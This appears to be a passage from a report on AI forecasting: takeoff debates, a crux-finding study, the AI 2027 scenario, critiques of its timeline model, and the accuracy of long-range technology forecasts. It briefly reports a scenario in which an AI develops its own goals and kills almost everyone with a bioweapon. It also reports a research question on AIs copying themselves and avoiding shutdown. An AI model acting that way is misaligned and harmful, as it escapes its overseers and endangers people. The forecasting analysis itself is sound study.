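Christiano had worried about this kind of luck in 2021. He later said he had thought that a program able to solve the more mechanical problems, but not hard combinatorics, would win gold in 10% to 20% of years. He was more accurate about which problems AI would find hard than about which kind of AI would solve the rest. He had mostly imagined a traditional theorem-proving program, but the winners were general language models writing ordinary prose.

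Each side can also find support for its theory in how the companies reached this result. OpenAI's project looks like the kind of clever insight Yudkowsky had in mind. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes three people working for two months, and one of them said the result surprised many of their colleagues. But Google solved the same five problems in the same week, and so did a smaller company, Harmonic, with a system that writes formal proofs. Models already on sale could solve some of the problems and came close on others. Christiano would expect several competitors in a crowded field to arrive together, slightly ahead of the public models, and the Olympiad was a crowded field by 2025, even if it wasn't one in 2021.

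### What each theory has to explain

Some broader evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more useful than the Olympiad, although nobody recorded in advance how likely it was under each theory.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen steadily since it sped up in 2024. This fits Christiano's theory better than Yudkowsky's, but the test is weak because averaging many benchmarks hides a jump on any one of them, and Yudkowsky expects the decisive jump at a level AI hasn't reached. If Yudkowsky had given such steadiness a 60% chance and Christiano 90%, the result would raise the odds of Christiano's theory over Yudkowsky's by half. The 2024 speed-up favors Yudkowsky, since it coincided with a new kind of model, but it was a change in the rate of progress, not one developer's leap past everyone else.

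AI companies also report that AI is doing more of their research, as in OpenAI's figures on internal research tasks and METR's investigation inside Anthropic, described earlier. Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect AI to accelerate research and disagree only about how abruptly, so the start of that acceleration hardly favors either view. If it continues, Narayanan and Kapoor will have more to explain, though they can answer that faster invention doesn't make hospitals or courts adopt the results any faster, and that companies have an interest in describing their own products as good researchers.

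Their theory, the least alarming of the three, does best on adoption, because firms' use of AI has grown slowly while the models have improved quickly. Slow adoption is a problem for Christiano, who expects large economic effects to build up before AI becomes powerful enough to be an extreme danger. It hardly counts against Yudkowsky's theory, the most alarming of the three, because he never expected AI to transform the economy first.

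A forecaster could tell these three views apart by the order of events. It would count against Christiano if AI came to do most AI research while the rest of the economy had barely changed, and against Yudkowsky if the economy changed a great deal first. If AI researchers became far more productive and the economy was still changing slowly ten years later, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the strongest case.

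### Two groups look for their cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, made a more organized attempt to find such tests. It published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", which Philip Tetlock co-wrote. The researchers recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The worried group were all specialists and gave a median probability of 20%. The unworried group were mostly superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, and gave a median of 0.12%.

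The participants worked together to find cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points between the groups by only about one point. Neither group moved much toward the other during the project.

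The arithmetic of updating helps explain why good cruxes are rare. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and gives a crux a 40% chance of coming true. They would raise their estimate to 29% if it did and lower it to 14% if it didn't, for a weighted average of 20%, as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose an unworried forecaster stays near zero either way. If both give the crux a 40% chance, neither can expect the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates, because the possible widening and narrowing cancel out on average.

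The gap can be expected to narrow only if they also disagree about the crux. If the unworried forecaster gives the crux a 10% chance, an observer who splits the difference at 25% expects the worried forecaster to end up at 17.75%, narrowing the gap by a little over two points. A good crux must therefore matter to at least one side, and the two sides must forecast it differently. Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding cruxes that met the second requirement because they expected most of the same things in the near term.

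The two groups agreed more about the distant future. When asked about a wider set of very bad effects from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being, the worried group gave a median probability of 40% and the unworried group 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon and how severe the harm would be. Questions that resolve by 2030 are poorly suited to settling whether the harm comes in the 2080s or the 2500s.

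The study had only 22 participants, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed, so its figures don't represent experts in general. Like Christiano's planned updates, the 5% is also a forecast of how people would change their minds. They may move more or less than they predicted once the event has happened and people around them are discussing it.

### Common ground in 2025

In November 2025, *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. According to the statement, much of their disagreement depends on "strong AGI", roughly an AI that can do nearly everything people can. The two sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if somebody built and deployed it in the near future.

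They also agreed that AI would probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks while still failing at some everyday tasks, and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor way to choose between the theories. Both sides thought that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, and that nobody had solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue its developers' goals.

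Both sides supported more transparency from AI companies and more expertise in government. They thought it would be bad if a company secretly used AI to improve AI very quickly, and that governments should watch for signs of this. They could agree on this without agreeing on how likely it was, because the effort of watching for it is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

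## How has the AI 2027 scenario fared so far?

By August 2026, AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, according to the AI Futures Project, which published the story in April 2025. *AI 2027* is the fullest recent attempt to use one detailed story as a forecast. The project has since compared it with events several times and published new dates. But the project has done most of the grading itself, and the boldest part of the story takes place in 2027.

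### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to *AI 2027*

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that described the next five years of AI. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond but, as he wrote when he introduced the AI Futures Project's sequel, AI 2027, he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 post might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years." Alexander isn't a neutral judge, because he helped write the post's sequel, *AI 2027*. Many other people also made forecasts in 2021, and readers mostly remember the ones that did well. The post is a good reason to take Kokotajlo's near-term forecasts seriously, but it ends before AI transforms its own development, which is the central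 event of *AI 2027*.

Eli Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft of the new story in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined them in mid-2024. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team worked through the story period by period and used war games to find developments they might otherwise have missed.

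The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents are unreliable in 2025, but by early 2026 they help it improve its algorithms 50% faster. China steals its best model in February 2027. AI takes over the company's coding soon afterward and by the end of the year is better than people at every intellectual task. When signs appear that the AI has goals of its own, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the committee votes against slowing down, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

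Lifland and his coauthors thought the first ending was more likely. They wrote the second to find out what success would require, and because a single ending might have made them look too confident. Lifland said they tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. The ending they published therefore depends on some luck.

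Lifland also thinks the team probably included too few extraordinary events. A writer who picks the most likely development every month will leave out an event with a 3% monthly chance, even though it has a 60% chance of happening within thirty months.

### A likely year, but not the median

AI 2027 treated 2027 as one of the most likely years for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was already later when the scenario was published. His median had been close to 2027 when the team began writing, and they kept the date partly because moving the whole story would have taken a lot of work. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030.

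2027 was therefore roughly the AI Futures Project's modal year, but the group chose the speed of events within it differently. It called the AI's progress that year, from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything, "roughly our median guess", and added that progress could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Readers had to keep track of both a modal starting date and a median speed.

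Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks, and many took 2027 as the date the authors expected. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its online model to show Kokotajlo's estimates by default instead of Lifland's, to reduce public confusion.

The story came only partly from the accompanying forecasting models, although many readers also assumed that the models had generated it. The team put its computing-power forecasts straight into the text, but it finished the models of AI's arrival and later acceleration when much of the story was already written. Lifland told AXRP that these models mainly explained the team's reasoning. An error in the timeline model therefore doesn't refute the story, though the story then has less support than it seemed to have.

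### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a detailed criticism of that model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The model predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of its two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The model gave a large weight, 45% in Lifland's case, to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

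If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *α*, then

time for *n* doublings = (*T*/*α*) × (1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*)

As *n* grows, the last factor approaches 1, so even infinitely many doublings take only *T*/*α* months. With *T* = 4.5 and *α* = 0.1, that is 45 months. The table, which counts ten years as 20,000 working hours, shows how little the starting point matters.

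| Starting horizon | Doublings needed to reach ten years | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user ran the model with the starting time horizon cut to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

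Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of doubling the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is. A weaker AI therefore belongs at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example.

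It doesn't help with the choice of *α*, which the original model fixed at 10% without any uncertainty. At 8% the horizon becomes infinite after 56 months, and at 15% after 30 months. METR had published only 11 data points, too few to distinguish between such values. To show this, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves that matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story, that put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. The AI 2027 team liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fitted in on their own blog.

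They still defended faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, with two arguments. The first is that time horizons are measured against people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If that AI needs only a finite amount of computing power, growth must at some point outpace an exponential. The second is that long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one.

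The critique had already questioned the second argument. An amateur can often do a week's work by following tutorials, while a year's work takes experience, and an AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The first argument is sounder but doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Lifland guessed that it would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he conceded that his curve was too aggressive at short horizons. That concession is serious because the model started at 15 minutes, although he also said that he should have given this kind of growth more than 45%.

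### The bug, the benchmark and the graph

In the model, AI also speeds up AI research, from 1.1 times the rate without AI at the start to about 8.5 times once a superhuman coder exists. Halfway there, the code sets the speedup to the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. titotal ran this formula backward and got 0.6 times for 2022, which would mean that AI was slowing research down.

Lifland had meant to average only the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Correcting the mistake moved the median arrival date back by nine months.

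The second, more elaborate method was supposed to begin with an S-shaped curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, well above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had already nearly leveled off. Lifland rightly replied that a ceiling below scores people had already reached made no sense. But the simulation never used the fitted curve. It used date ranges the forecasters chose themselves, and Jurkovic's was centered well before the dates the curve implied. Using judgment here was reasonable, but the write-up made the date ranges look as if they had been calculated from data.

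The most embarrassing mistake was a graph on the *AI 2027* website that showed time horizons curving upward but hadn't been produced by any version of the model. Its caption said each doubling was 15% easier, rather than the model's 10%. The graph also left out the two earliest AI models in METR's data, which would have made the fit look worse. Alexander and Kokotajlo plotted new AI models on versions of this curve, and Alexander called it "AI 2027's prediction". Lifland later plotted real runs of the simulation beside it and agreed that it wasn't representative.

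The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the problems the two found, along with a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The 27-month shift came almost entirely from correcting and improving the model rather than from changes in AI, so the original date was much less secure than its graphs suggested. But a 30% chance is still enough to make 2027 a year worth writing about, which was the more modest claim AI 2027 made.

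In his critique, titotal also argued that nobody should make life decisions using such a model. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that people can't avoid relying on some guess, since someone who enrolls in law school and refuses to think about AGI is in effect betting that it is far away. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a third writer accepted most of titotal's technical points but found him much too sure of his conclusion about life decisions. Both sides recommend plans that work under extreme uncertainty, so their practical advice would be similar, but they disagree about whether those plans should give special attention to AGI arriving within a few years.

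### Does a vivid story persuade more than it should?

Lifland told AXRP that one of his two reasons for writing a story was that it feels more pressing and real to readers than an abstract argument. This is also the main objection to using a story, because, as the experiments described earlier showed, a causal story can make an outcome seem more likely without adding any evidence. In titotal's view, *AI 2027* spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous, and few readers could tell how little the research supported the date.

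His other reason was that a specific story gives people something to disagree with. If someone predicts only that AI may become dangerous, a critic has little to check. Because the group published its assumptions and code, titotal could find the bug.

However, the story persuaded readers faster than its errors were exposed. The authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text before publication, but according to Lifland, hardly any of them looked at the timeline model, and none raised titotal's main criticisms. By the time somebody did, the story had already had a million visitors. Most of the mistakes were also in the code and appendices, not in the story. Concrete detail makes errors easier to find, but most readers of a gripping story won't look for them.

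### Grading the pace

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares the scenario with what had happened. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario. If a quantity took twelve months to grow as much as it did in six months in the scenario, its pace would be 50%.

They put the overall pace at about 65%, but this figure depends on how they combined the 15 predictions. They averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Weighting all the predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected that method because seven of the predictions were about computing power, and they considered AI's abilities a better guide to its progress. That reason is sensible, but other graders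 could reasonably have chosen differently.

One of the scenario's misses was its prediction that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The AI Futures Project called actual progress surprisingly slow. Most of the predictions without numbers were more accurate. AI agents struggled to find users in 2025, as predicted, while coding agents became popular. However, the race was closer than predicted, with the leading American company zero to two months ahead instead of three to nine.

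The group's preliminary estimate in July 2026 was 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of this rise may come from dropping older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress on SWE-bench Verified had been slow. But the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began, which makes the scenario's figures harder to reach. One author had earlier commented that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

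The update also reported some clear failures. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' research into one national effort by mid-2026. The authors saw no sign of this, though they thought their prediction that Chinese models would be six months behind was about right. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by mid-2026 in the scenario. The largest numerical error was in a survey of how much the public cared about AI, which showed no progress.

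A single pace figure can't represent a missed prediction like the one about China, because slowing the scenario to 75% speed only postpones the merger, which may never happen. Using one means assuming that the world is following the scenario's path and measuring only how fast.

### New dates and new yardsticks

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 28 months, until August 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until early 2028.

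The AI Futures Project's main forecasts come from a newer model, which it released in December 2025. The model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, a slightly lower bar than a superhuman coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

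One stated reason, the group's switch to METR's revised time horizons, was a response to data. But Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which would shorten the forecast by five to ten months at the doubling times METR published in January 2026, and by less if later doublings are faster. So the lower requirement could explain about a quarter to just over half of his eighteen-month move.

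A forecaster can reasonably change a requirement after seeing AI do more real work than its measured horizon suggests, because this is evidence that the measure understates what AI can do. But nobody could check whether the requirement should be three years or one, and readers who saw only the two dates would have assumed that AI progress had sped up by more than it had.

The authors acknowledged this weakness in August. They wrote that it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one from company revenue and one, their favorite, from how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the gain is 1. The simple version of the method assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate:

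months remaining = doubling time × log₂(gain needed / gain now)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speedup of 20 for an automated coder. The gain (the speedup minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table counts from August 2026 and replaces one of his assumptions at a time with another figure from the update.

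| Assumption | Months remaining | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Needed speedup is 32 | 25 | Autumn 2028 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | Late 2027 |
| Present speedup is only 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The requirement now matters much less than it did with time horizons, which is an improvement. The present speedup matters more, and nobody has measured it well. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that METR thought was biased downward. The fast doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. A reader of the update raised the more basic problem that making programmers faster doesn't show that AI could work without them.

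All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people chose the inputs for every method and the methods share one underlying model of how AI improves. The authors admitted that they might have leaned toward their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple speedup model before he chose his own inputs. By contrast, their co-author Brendan Halstead thought his model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high, so he lowered it to 60%.

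Overall, the August dates were slightly earlier than those of April. The group has pushed its forecasts back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026, which is more reassuring than a date that slips by a year every year. The August update also stated explicitly that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival won't count against them if a government slows development. Until then, the group's members hadn't agreed on this assumption, and some had made it while their published notes implied the opposite.

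### Who else could check?

Outsiders can recompute the grades because the group publishes its spreadsheets. But the group chose which predictions to count, how to weight them and, for quantities such as the speedup from AI, which value to treat as true. Independent graders would have to make those choices themselves. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is closer to an outside check because it scores a public survey of forecasts, but Epoch wrote it with the AI Futures Project.

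Even a neutral grader couldn't have tested the most important claims in AI 2027 by August 2026. AI 2027 bases its first two years largely on extending existing trends, and describes everything after 2026 as much less certain. Many people who reject the rest of the scenario also expected those trends to continue, so progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace is only weak evidence for its theory over rival ones. One commenter on the February grading wrote that predictions about whether an AI shares its developers' goals can't be graded until something goes badly wrong.

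The better test will come after a company automates its coding. In the scenario, superintelligence follows about a year later. In August the authors made their model's fastest takeoffs less likely, because they had left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI with each new method. If people still have to do most of a company's other research two or three years after AI starts writing all its software, the theory behind *AI 2027* will be in doubt, even if the scenario's account of 2025 was accurate.

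## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

In published studies, graders have judged between 14% and 89% of long-range technology forecasts to be correct. Much of that variation comes from differences in grading rules. In the best study of probability forecasts over periods of up to 25 years, specialists showed skill in one of the two subjects but had no advantage in the other.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more, so in 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed earlier forecasts of that length. His main finding was that past forecasting exercises are hard to learn from.

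Many of the forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Other forecasts are clear, but nobody collected the data needed to grade them. For example, a 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources graders found gave different figures, partly because one counted only people aged 15 and over.

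Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time, to show how hard the questions were. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a forecaster with a perfect record had skill or only predicted things that were nearly certain.

Muehlhauser also noted that in many exercises nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. He added that very few studies could show which methods made forecasts better.

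Whether a precise forecast counts as accurate can depend on the grading rule. Muehlhauser's examples of precise forecasts include one from 1972 that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was wrong if it had to come true on time, but right if the grader allows an error of a few years, or of 3% in the level. A grader could also point out that the forecast rise since 1972 was about a quarter too large.

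### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright found that about 45% of the forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of a hundred innovations were accurate. Eight judges independently rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

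The rule is so strict that a forecast fails if seven judges give it a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, because the average is then 2.125. The judges differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had arrived, and they disagreed most about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than their results justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Their second list, of "less likely" possibilities, had odds that imply probabilities of 17% to 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they put everything on the first list above 83%. If they gave each of the hundred innovations a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

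This shows that the forecasters were overconfident, but not that they were bad at choosing technologies. Nobody asked informed people in 1967 how many of the hundred they expected to arrive, so we can't tell whether 45 is a good result. It would be good if they had expected only twenty, but poor if they had expected seventy.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst-rated included human hibernation.

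### Is a forecast wrong if the date is wrong?

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, graded forecasts from a set of 300 on timing. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. For example, a ten-year forecast made in 1990 had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

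Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that about 38% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the longer forecasts had wider windows for success. The 14% applies only to horizons of 11 to 20 years, because Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers.

They concluded that long-term forecasts have "a worse success rate than a random guess", a line quoted in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy paper about predicting the far future. But that rate depends on what the guesser is assumed to know. Suppose every predicted technology arrives within the next forty years, with each year equally likely. A twenty-year forecast counts as correct if the technology arrives within a twelve-year window, so it would succeed 30% of the time by luck.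 If half the technologies never arrive, the figure drops to 15%, about what the forecasters achieved. Muehlhauser did not find the study's own version of a random guess convincing.

Under a timing rule, a forecast also gets the same grade whether the technology arrives earlier than predicted or never arrives. Fye and colleagues found that expert forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Someone deciding whether to prepare for a technology at all may care more about whether it will arrive than when.

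Open Philanthropy then paid the same research company for a larger study of long-range forecasts, using the same 30% rule. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) took 761 gradable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins's team could establish the outcomes of 435 and analyzed 423. This time, forecasts in every time range beat an uninformed guess, and no range was more accurate than another.

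Mullins contradicts the earlier study on both points. This may be because her documents also covered population, energy and natural resources, where change is often slow. It may also be because the team had to leave out more than 40% of the gradable forecasts, many for lack of good information, and the subjects that governments measure carefully may also be easier to predict.

Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study he commissioned. The study treats every forecast as a claim about when something will *first* happen, which can produce odd grades. For example, the carbon dioxide level in 2000 was lower than predicted, but the forecast counts as a success because the study allows a 28-year forecast to be off by more than eight years.

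### War in 2020, as seen from the 1990s

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached the most favorable verdict. They collected 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average grade was 0.76.

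The graders required only that any country have a working system that had passed its tests, or that a company offer one for sale. Kott and Perconti had a good reason not to require adoption by armies, since an army may not buy a weapon until it has a war to fight. But their rule is much easier to satisfy than one that requires widespread use.

They also tried two looser measures. Counting every forecast that was at least half true gave 81%, though requiring forecasts to be *more* than half true would give 73%. Counting every forecast that pointed to a promising and active area of research gave 89%, but by that measure a forecast of fusion power would have counted as a success in almost any decade since the 1950s.

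The table applies three of these rules to an imaginary forecast, made in 1995, that a technology will be available in 2020.

| What happens | Within 30% of the forecast's length | Available by the date | Promising research area |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives in 2005 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| It arrives in 2018 | Right | Right | Right |
| It arrives in 2024 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Research advances, but it never arrives | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

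So the 14% and the 76% can't be compared directly. Some of the gap may reflect better forecasters or easier questions, but it's impossible to tell how much without grading both sets of forecasts by the same rule.

Kott and Perconti also discarded forecasts that were too vague to assess, which probably raised the score. They removed caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became a flat prediction. This may have made cautious writers look wrong more often. Their list includes opposite predictions about electromagnetic guns on aircraft, made by two authors. At least one of these must be wrong, so the average describes the literature of the 1990s better than it describes any one forecaster.

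They think a more serious limitation is that they didn't count the technologies nobody predicted. A list of predictions could get a perfect score and still leave out the invention that decides the next war. This is a large gap for forecasters of transformative technology, because missing a technology altogether may be their worst mistake.

Forecasts about information technology were again the most accurate. Those about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate. Albright argues that forecasters had a trend to extend, because computing power was already rising and its cost falling in 1967. This fits the evidence on cost trends described earlier, but none of these studies tested it.

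Kott and Perconti compare their result with a study that checked 18 predictions about mental health care after thirty years and found 13 (72%) correct. That rate is similar to theirs, but someone tossing a coin for each prediction would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

### Famous futurists

Graders disagree even more when they judge an individual forecaster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published many predictions for 2009 and 2019 in a 1999 book. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and found 86% correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong accepted fewer than half of the predictions for 2009, and later judged more than half of those for 2019 false. In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

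Differences that large must come partly from which predictions each grader counted and how literally they read them. For example, given a prediction that people will mostly talk to their computers, one grader might give credit because voice assistants exist, while another might give none because most people still type.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published an assessment of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. A research firm he had commissioned collected and graded the predictions. It marked fewer than half of them correct, and Heinlein did much worse than the other two. Karnofsky summarized the record of futurists as "fine". Luu, who compares his own grades with other people's evaluations, judges futurists much more harshly.

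The two readings partly answer different questions. A good number of correct and difficult predictions, even among many failures, is an encouraging sign that some people can foresee technology decades ahead. But the failures matter just as much in deciding whether to believe a futurist's next confident statement, and for that purpose a hit rate below one half is bad. The writers gave no probabilities, so we cannot tell whether they knew which of their predictions were long shots.

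Luu also compared the habits of good and bad predictors, and concluded that the good ones acquired deep, specific knowledge of their subject. This is plausible, but with so few people it is hard to tell whether that habit or luck made them accurate.

### Do forecasts get worse with distance?

Scoring probabilities avoids some of these arguments, but few old forecasts include probabilities. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* used about 45,000 forecasts from each of Metaculus and PredictionBook, two websites where mostly amateur forecasters give probabilities. The forecasts were made between one day and ten years ahead.

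Forecasts on any one question generally became more accurate as its resolution date approached. But when niplav compared different questions, the longer-range ones had slightly better forecasts, probably because people ask different things about the distant future, such as whether a slow trend will continue. Comparing accuracy across time horizons is therefore misleading unless the questions stay the same.

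These data also provide little evidence about longer horizons. niplav fitted curves to estimate how far ahead forecasts would remain better than chance. Depending on the method, the estimates ranged from less than a day to much longer than the age of the universe.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to the research for *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked some participants for probabilities on the same questions over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022, he and his colleagues could score all of these forecasts.

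Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged whether each of 21 countries or other actors would openly become a nuclear power, which required at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues counted as specialists those who said the subject was part of their professional work. There were four nuclear specialists in 1988, and eleven nuclear specialists and nine border specialists in 1997.

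The forecasters were compared with a formula that always predicts the base rate for the period. The formula had an unfair advantage because it used the actual frequencies, which nobody could have known in advance. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale (lower is better).

| Subject | Years ahead | Events that happened | Base-rate formula | Other forecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
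| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all periods, nuclear specialists scored 0.034 and the others 0.057, where lower is better. The specialists scored 0.097 on borders, slightly worse than the others' 0.092. Both groups beat the border base rates, though by much less at 25 years than at 5 or 10.

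The nuclear specialists were selective about where they predicted proliferation. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases in which a country became a nuclear power and 9% to the rest. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. In 1997, one specialist wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

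The main weakness of the result is that those three countries supply every nuclear event in the data. The statistical test that favors the specialists treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate observations, although Pakistan alone appears in six of them. The specialists' advantage is therefore less certain than the test suggests.

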